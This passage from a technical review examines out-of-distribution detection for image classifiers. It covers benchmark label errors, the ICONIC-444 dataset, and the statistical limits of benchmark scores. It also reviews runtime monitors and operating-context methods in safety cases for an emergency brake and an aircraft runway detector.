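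When Rozumnyi and colleagues supplied the correct names of the 522 kinds of thing in the collection, the same model's FPR@95 fell to 6.0%. The model's representation therefore contained enough information to separate most of the images, but the check needed the names to use it. This illustrates the earlier result that the best test requires a named alternative.

### What it means for an "inside" image to be outside

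Earlier benchmarks counted the 655 images as ID, so they scored a correct flag on any of them as a false alarm. The effect on published scores is probably small. A threshold that accepts 95% of the 50,000 validation images flags 2,500 of them. The 655 images could make up about a quarter of those 2,500, but the best ImageNet classifier in the study would flag only about 230 of the 655.

Whether these images count as OOD depends on the definition. Their content is outside ImageNet's list of classes, so a network limited to that list can't label them correctly. But they were collected in the same way as the rest of ImageNet, so by source they are ID. The training set probably contains similar labelling mistakes, and a network may have learned from pictures of clouds labelled "wool". A detector that accepts the cloudy sky as ID is then correct about the picture's source, even though the network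 will label it incorrectly.

The 655 images are also unusually difficult. People had accepted each one as an example of its ImageNet label, and more than half show a close relative of that class, such as a tayra labelled "weasel". The FPR@95 of 64.4% applies to these images, and a random unfamiliar photograph would usually be easier to detect.

### A trained class marked as outside

A benchmark's labels can also be wrong about a whole class. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, July 2026) reports an audit of a detector for scanned documents. The detector had an AUROC of 0.326 when memos were the outside class, because the network had trained on memos and the data that defined "normal" for the detector included them. The detector correctly treated memos as familiar, but the benchmark counted this as an error.

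Balachandran then deleted the memos from the training data and retrained the network. The AUROC rose to 0.911. The original network had an AUROC of 0.936 on advertisements, a class that really was absent from its training data.

An AUROC below 0.5 doesn't prove that a benchmark has this fault. The density model in the earlier experiments had an AUROC of 0.105 for house numbers, although it had never trained on them. A better check is to remove the suspect class from the data that defines "normal" and refit the detector, without retraining the network. In 20 comparisons on small photographs, the better of two standard detectors had an AUROC between 0.25 and 0.78 with the class included and between 0.81 and 1.00 without it.

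Balachandran also proposed a quicker warning sign: a classifier trained with the correct labels separates the two groups almost perfectly while ordinary detectors do poorly. Of 24 standard pairings of image collections and networks, the sign appeared in only one, a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10, which is a difficult pair but has no leak. The fault therefore seems to be a risk mainly when researchers split one dataset into inside and outside classes, as they often do to make a test harder.

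### Taking labels from the object itself

ICONIC-444, published in January 2026, contains 3.1 million images from an industrial sorting machine that photographs small objects as they fall past a camera. The operators loaded one of 444 materials at a time, inspected and cleaned the machine after each run, and photographed each object only once. Each image's label is the material they loaded, so nobody had to judge what the picture shows. The labels can therefore separate 12 varieties of wheat that most people couldn't tell apart in a photograph.

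The collection also lets researchers choose how fine a distinction a detector must make. In one task, the ID classes are the 12 wheats, other foods are "near" outside images, and non-food materials such as glass and stones are "far" ones. "Extreme" images come from public photo collections, and "synthetic" ones imitate faults such as a broken camera. The table gives averages over four tasks and two types of network for two of the 22 detectors tested. GRAM, the best overall, uses relationships between features in the network's intermediate layers.

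| Outside images | GRAM, accepting 95% of ID | GRAM, accepting 99% of ID | Maximum softmax probability, accepting 95% of ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 36% | 55% | 69% |
| Far | 20% | 37% | 61% |
| Extreme | 0% | 0% | 57% |
| Synthetic | 0.4% | 2.4% | 62% |

*ICONIC-444* recommends the stricter 99% setting because a food company can rarely afford to throw away 5% of its good products. At that setting, GRAM accepts more than a third of the far images, although its AUROC for them is 0.94.

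People decide which objects count as near, even when every object is carefully labelled. The four groups differ greatly in difficulty for GRAM but are almost equally hard for the maximum softmax probability. Individual materials don't always follow the intended order either. In a task with almonds as the ID classes, GRAM accepted 91% of wood pellets but 79% of blanched peanuts, although peanuts are food and look much more like almonds to a person.

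### What a benchmark score supports

A benchmark can measure how often a detector accepts images from one named collection. If *n* images are independent draws from that source and the true rate is *p*, the standard error of the measured rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a rate of 65% on the 655 images of Fi-ImageNet-1k, the standard error is 1.9 percentage points. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared this sampling error with the effect of choosing a collection by repeatedly drawing 655 images from each of 14 other outside collections. The results varied by 1.4 to 1.8 points between draws from the same collection and by 12.7 to 16.4 points between collections. Adding images from the same collection reduces only the variation between draws.

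Scores can also be used to rank detectors on the named collection. In the same experiment, 655 images were enough to rank the 21 detectors in nearly the same order as the full collection, but not to separate the top few reliably. The order may change with another collection. For example, methods that adjust a network's internal activity do relatively well on ImageNet but fell behind methods that use features on ICONIC-444. Wang and colleagues warn that a narrow collection, such as one of only textures, can favour a detector that happens to suit it.

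Tuning can make a score look even better. In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019) found, as Lee and Kang did, that detectors performed worse on an outside collection that was not used for tuning. Testing on such a collection is more realistic, but researchers still choose the collection.

To predict how many outside images a system will accept in use, developers would also need to know what those images will be. EVA02-L with the ViM detector accepts 1.2% of the iNaturalist plants and 68.2% of Fi-ImageNet-1k. If one outside image in ten resembles those in Fi-ImageNet-1k and the rest resemble the iNaturalist plants, the detector will accept about 8% of them. If half do, it will accept about 35%. Bitterwolf and colleagues doubt that a "true" distribution of outside images always exists, so they ask researchers to publish a result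 for every class instead of only an average. Developers can then look up the kinds of image they expect, but not kinds missing from the benchmark.

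## Monitors in aircraft, vehicles and other safety-critical systems

Engineers of safety-critical systems specify the context in which a system will operate, which limits the images it should receive, and then argue that the system is safe in that context. The argument and its evidence form a safety case, which Hodge and colleagues call the most widely used way to decide whether an autonomous system is safe enough. A check on incoming images can contribute evidence, but how its error rates affect safety depends on what the system does after the check flags an image.

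### A pedestrian brake with an autoencoder

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for an emergency brake that runs only in a driving simulator. It covers a narrow operating context, in which the car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h.

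SMIRK's radar detects objects on a collision course. If a collision is less than four seconds away, a neural network searches the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an autoencoder compresses and reconstructs the part of the image around the person. The autoencoder was trained mainly on pictures of pedestrians, so it should reconstruct other objects less accurately. If the average squared reconstruction error is above 0.004, SMIRK treats the object as outside the training distribution and does not brake.

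A false alarm from this check therefore stops the car from braking for a real person. A miss by the check can make the car brake for something that isn't a pedestrian, which Borg and colleagues call ghost braking. They rate a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, but the driver can still brake in that case and can do almost nothing about ghost braking. They added the autoencoder to prevent ghost braking.

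A separate team tested SMIRK on 208,884 simulated images of cubes, pyramids and three people who did not appear in the training images: a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker.

| Measure | Limit | Network alone | Network with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Images with a missed pedestrian, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
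| Sequences of five frames with two or more misses, within 80 m | 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

With the autoencoder, SMIRK rejected every cube and pyramid. Most of the remaining false detections were distant children whose position the network had marked too loosely, and braking for them would have been right. But the number of images with a missed pedestrian within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927. The autoencoder removed about nine correct detections for every false one. That ratio doesn't predict what would happen on a road, because 97% of the test images showed a pedestrian.

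The safety case is also inconsistent about the third limit. The written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-frame sequences, but Borg and colleagues judge the results against 3%, and SMIRK meets only the 3% limit.

The false alarms were concentrated on the construction worker, who accounts for 92% of the extra missed images. With the autoencoder, SMIRK missed the worker in 3.8% of images and the businesswoman in 0.13%. The operating context explicitly includes road workers, but the pedestrians in the training images all wore casual or business clothes, so the autoencoder sometimes flagged the worker as out of distribution.

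Several design choices limit what the autoencoder can detect. Borg and colleagues first gave it the whole image, which looked promising for detecting nightfall and heavy fog, but a cube on the road changed the reconstruction error too little. They switched to the area around the detected object. They also turned the check off for objects closer than 10 metres, where there were few training images and the errors for cylinders and pedestrians overlapped.

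Once SMIRK flags an object as out-of-distribution, it ignores that object for the rest of the encounter. If it flags an object wrongly even once before braking starts, the driver has to stop the car.

In 25 simulated encounters with a pedestrian, SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity every time and avoided a collision in 23. It did not brake in any of 13 encounters with plain shapes, or in 13 repeats with slightly different speeds and distances. Even if those 26 runs were a random sample of such encounters, the true rate of ghost braking could still be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence.

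Borg and colleagues conclude that they have enough evidence that the machine-learning component is safe within its operating context. This conclusion is fair for the simulator, where only scripted objects appear on the road. They warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle. Real roads have deer, bins and cardboard figures, but the evidence on out-of-distribution objects covers only a few geometric shapes.

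The safety case follows ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard that was still a draft when they wrote and that covers hazards arising even though no part has failed. As they describe the process, engineers first test known hazardous scenarios, then look for unknown ones and estimate how likely a vehicle is to encounter them. The cubes and pyramids belong to the first step, so rejecting all of them doesn't show how likely a vehicle is to encounter an unknown hazardous scenario.

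### Three monitors for a runway detector

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues tested three kinds of monitor on the same aircraft system in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (April 2026). The system's neural network draws a box around the runway in a picture taken during landing, and the aircraft could then use the box to calculate its position.

The operating context covers landings in clear daylight on a runway that has distinctive markings and is entirely visible in the picture. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and within 4° to either side of the approach path. Similar limits apply to the angle of descent and to the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw.

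Dario and colleagues found that 36% of the 12,212 synthetic images in an existing training collection fell outside these limits, and removed those images before training.

The three monitors work as follows:

- The operating-conditions monitor compares the aircraft's recorded position and angles with the written limits.
- The input monitor measures an image's brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges, and flags the image if any of them is extreme compared with the training images.
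- The model monitor compares the network's logits for each box with the logits it produced for correct detections in training.

Dario and colleagues use the term "OOD monitor" only for monitors that don't use the network's internal values or output. They argue that unusual logits could come from an unusual image or from the network misreading an ordinary one, and we can't tell from a flag based on logits which happened. Their definition also excludes the maximum softmax probability and the Mahalanobis distance, which use values from the network's output or from inside it. They would judge these methods by whether they catch the network's errors.

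The first test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training set. The network made an error on 20.2% of the images, under a strict rule for how closely its box had to match the true one. Dario and colleagues report how many errors and correct answers each monitor rejected, as shares of all the images. We can use these figures to calculate the network's error rate on the images each monitor rejected and on those it accepted.

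| Monitor | Images flagged | Error rate on flagged images | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 20.5% | 22% | 19.6% |
| Input | 19.1% | 21% | 19.9% |
| Model | 10.6% | 38% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 24% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught 48% of the errors. Dario and colleagues note that this is close to the sum of what each caught alone, and conclude that the monitors complement one another. But flagging 40.8% of the images at random would catch about 41% of the errors. The operating-conditions and input monitors did little better than chance at finding errors on this test, and most of the gain over chance came from the model monitor. However, the main purpose of the operating-conditions monitor is to keep the system within the conditions its safety argument covers, not to find errors.

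The input monitor also flagged more ordinary images than expected from its threshold. Dario and colleagues give 1% as an example of the cut-off for extreme values. If they used 1% at each end of the range for all four measurements, the monitor should flag at most 8% of images from the training distribution, but it flagged 19%. Some test images broke the written limits, which may explain part of the excess. Another likely cause is that the training images showed only 22 runways, so even thousands of images captured little of the variation in how runways look.

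In a second test, they damaged the same images with blur, noise, fog and excess brightness, at three strengths each. The input monitor caught every error under even the lightest noise, but it flagged 99.8% of the noisy images, and the network classified 68% of them correctly. In the thickest fog, it flagged 95% of images, although the network classified 71% correctly. Under a medium-strength frosted-glass effect, the network's error rate rose to 39%, and the monitor caught only 16% of the errors.

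The operating-conditions monitor couldn't detect any of this damage because the aircraft's recorded position was unchanged. The written context excludes fog, but the data contained no weather measurements for the monitor to check.

Dario and colleagues think it acceptable to reject most damaged images, because such damage is rare. That depends on whether the aircraft can land safely without the camera. They also conclude that the monitors reject too many correct answers for use in a safety-critical system.

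### Conditions that a sensor can measure

Determining whether an aircraft is within three nautical miles of a runway differs from determining whether an image belongs to a distribution, because the specification sets the distance limit and a second instrument can check the result. The remaining uncertainty comes from sensor error, which engineers can measure in advance.

Suppose a car's operating context allows up to 20 mm of rain an hour, and its rain gauge has random errors with a standard deviation of 1 mm an hour. The developers make the system stop when the gauge reads 18 or more. If the true rainfall is 20, the reading will fall below 18 2.3% of the time, and heavier rain is even less likely to be missed. Averaging four independent readings would halve the standard deviation. Unlike the miss rate of an image check, the 2.3% figure requires no assumption about an outside source.

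This certainty covers only conditions that the system has a sensor for. A position sensor can't detect whether a parked vehicle hides part of the runway, so the system has to analyse the image again to check that the runway is fully visible. Still, "Is any of the runway hidden?" is an easier question than "Is this picture out-of-distribution?", because developers can collect labelled examples of both answers.

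Meeting the written conditions also doesn't show that the network has learned to handle them. In the first landing test, the network was wrong on 19.6% of the images that passed the operating-conditions monitor. A 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), quoted by Dario and colleagues, defines the ODD as the conditions under which an AI component is designed to work as intended. This definition describes what the designers intended, so showing that the component does work in those conditions requires separate evidence.

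### Deriving the operating context from recordings

Engineers usually describe the operating context early in a project, using expert knowledge. This is hard when conditions depend on one another in complicated ways, as landing speed depends on weather and visibility. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, January 2026) proposes deriving the context from recordings of measured values such as altitude and speed.

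Their method places a bell-shaped curve, called a kernel, around each recorded state $x_i$. The height of the curve at a new state *x* is $\alpha_i(x)$, which is 1 at the recording itself and falls towards 0 with distance. The method combines the heights into one number, the affinity:

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N} \big(1 - \alpha_i(x)\big)$$

Suppose an aircraft has flown at altitudes of 1,000 and 1,100 metres, and the curve around each altitude has a standard deviation of 100 metres. An altitude of 1,050 metres then has an affinity of 0.99, and 1,400 metres has an affinity of 0.01. In practice, the method sets the width of each curve from the distances between neighbouring recordings, and isolated recordings get narrower curves.

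A state counts as inside the region if its affinity reaches a threshold. Christensen and colleagues set the threshold by conformal calibration on held-out recordings, so developers can choose what share of similar states the region may wrongly exclude.

Developers may also have recordings they know are outside the operating context. The method requires each of these to have an affinity below a chosen limit, such as 0.01, and doesn't build kernels around them. It finds the outside recording with the highest affinity, narrows the kernel that contributes most to that affinity, and repeats until every outside recording is below the limit. In the altitude example, an outside recording at 1,200 metres would start with an affinity of 0.66, and the method would first narrow the kernel around 1,100 metres.

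Narrowing a kernel can also exclude good states from the region. In 72 tests on artificial data, up to 5.0% of new inside points that had passed the threshold fell below it after the kernel was narrowed.

Christensen and colleagues tried the method on two experimental components of a system that helps pilots avoid collisions, one that advises on vertical movement and one that advises on horizontal movement. The correct operating context was already known for both, so they could check the derived regions against it with a million test points for each component. More than 99% of the points that the regions accepted were inside the correct context. But with a threshold meant to exclude 10% of inside states, the regions accepted only 59% of the inside points for the vertical component and 46% for the horizontal one.

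These results are consistent with the calibration, because the 10% applies to states like those in the recordings, while half of the test points were spread evenly over a range that the recordings only partly covered. How often a region wrongly excludes states depends on which states we test, just as a check's false-alarm rate depends on which images count as ID.

In another experiment, Christensen and colleagues removed one region of the vertical component's recordings and treated it as forbidden. The smallest convex region around the remaining recordings accepted 54.7% of fresh points from the forbidden region. The kernel method accepted 4.2% without outside recordings and 0.55% with outside recordings from that region. A developer who doesn't know that a region is dangerous will have no such recordings. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the adjustment guarantees a low affinity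 only at the outside points it was given.

They also warn that the derived region shows where recordings are dense, which may differ from where the system is safe. The region will include a dangerous approach if pilots often flew it, and will leave out a safe one if nobody recorded it. They therefore recommend the method as a supplement to expert knowledge and as one piece of evidence in a larger safety case.

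Deriving the context from the training data also makes mistakes harder to find. When people write the limits independently, engineers can compare them with the data, as Dario and colleagues did when they found that 36% of their training images broke the limits. If the limits come from the same data, the two will agree almost automatically, and engineers can no longer use the comparison to find what is missing.

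### Outside is not unsafe, and inside is not safe

Hodge and colleagues criticize some researchers for treating in-distribution data as "safe" and out-of-distribution data as "unsafe", then using a detector's accuracy to measure how safely the system will operate.

An autonomous system can handle an unfamiliar situation safely, as the runway detector did on most of the foggy images. But the developers' safety argument rests on assumptions about the operating context, so they can't rely on it outside that context. A flag can justify caution for that reason alone, even if the network's answer is right.

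The reverse error, where a situation is inside the operating context but still unsafe, is more dangerous. Besides the holes in a model described earlier, Hodge and colleagues list incomplete specifications as a cause. They use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people want a system to do and what they manage to specify. For example, a specification might allow driving in clear daylight because nobody thought about a low sun shining straight into the camera. An operating-conditions monitor can enforce only the specified limits, so it would accept the glare.

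A detector's accuracy also doesn't determine the safety of the system around it. Hodge and colleagues point out that a system that works correctly 99% of the time may still cause serious hazards in the other 1%. They add that most research is on how out-of-distribution images affect the network, not on how those effects carry through to the whole system.

To know how many dangerous errors an OOD detector prevents, a developer needs several rates, and a benchmark provides estimates of at most two of them. Suppose a vehicle meets ten objects outside the training distribution in every 1,000 hours of driving. The detector misses 20% of them, the network is wrong about half of those it misses, and the vehicle's other sensors fail to correct one error in ten. That gives 0.1 dangerous errors per 1,000 hours, and halving the miss rate would prevent 0.05 of them. If the network's errors on ID images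 cause one more dangerous error in the same period, even a perfect detector would cut the total by only about 9%.

Hodge and colleagues recommend setting measurable targets for a detector early in development, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". This is good advice, provided the target also specifies which out-of-distribution images the developers will use to measure the detection rate.

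### What a 1% false-alarm rate means in use

A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so a check with a false-alarm rate of 1% per frame would raise an average of 1,080 false alarms an hour.

An aircraft at 140 knots covers the last three nautical miles before the runway in about 77 seconds. At 30 frames a second, its camera would record about 2,300 frames, and a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 23 false alarms per landing. The three monitors in the landing study rejected correct answers on 31% of all images. At that rate, the aircraft would lose about 720 usable frames per landing. As with the drives described earlier, most of the losses would probably occur in a few landings.

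Engineers can reduce alarms by running the check less often. SMIRK uses its autoencoder only when the radar predicts a collision and the network has found a pedestrian. If that happened for 20 frames an hour, a 1% false alarm rate would produce one false alarm every five hours on average. But each would matter much more than a false alarm on an empty road, because it would cancel braking when a person may be in front of the car.

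The harm from a false alarm also depends on the fallback. An aircraft with another reliable source of position can ignore a few rejected frames with little effect. But if each alarm makes the pilots abandon the landing, even one false alarm in 100 landings may be too many.

### Two claims about the runway detector

The landing study's results could support a claim such as this:

On 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways not used in training, the three monitors together flagged 48% of the images where the runway detector made an error and 39% of those where it did not.

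The claim specifies the images, the monitors and what counts as a success, and other researchers could repeat the count. It also includes both percentages, which show how little the monitors distinguish errors from correct answers. If the images were independent, the 48% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. The true margin is probably wider because many images show the same runway.

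The results could not support this claim:

> If an image passes all three monitors, the aircraft is within its operating context and can rely on the detected runway.

None of the monitors measured the weather or checked whether the whole runway was visible, so an image could pass while breaking the written conditions. The detector was also wrong on 17.7% of the images that passed. Because every test image was synthetic, the study has no error rate for a real camera on a real approach. To make a claim about flight, developers would need recordings from many separate landings, with errors counted per landing, and evidence that the aircraft stays safe both when a monitor flags an image and when it misses an error.
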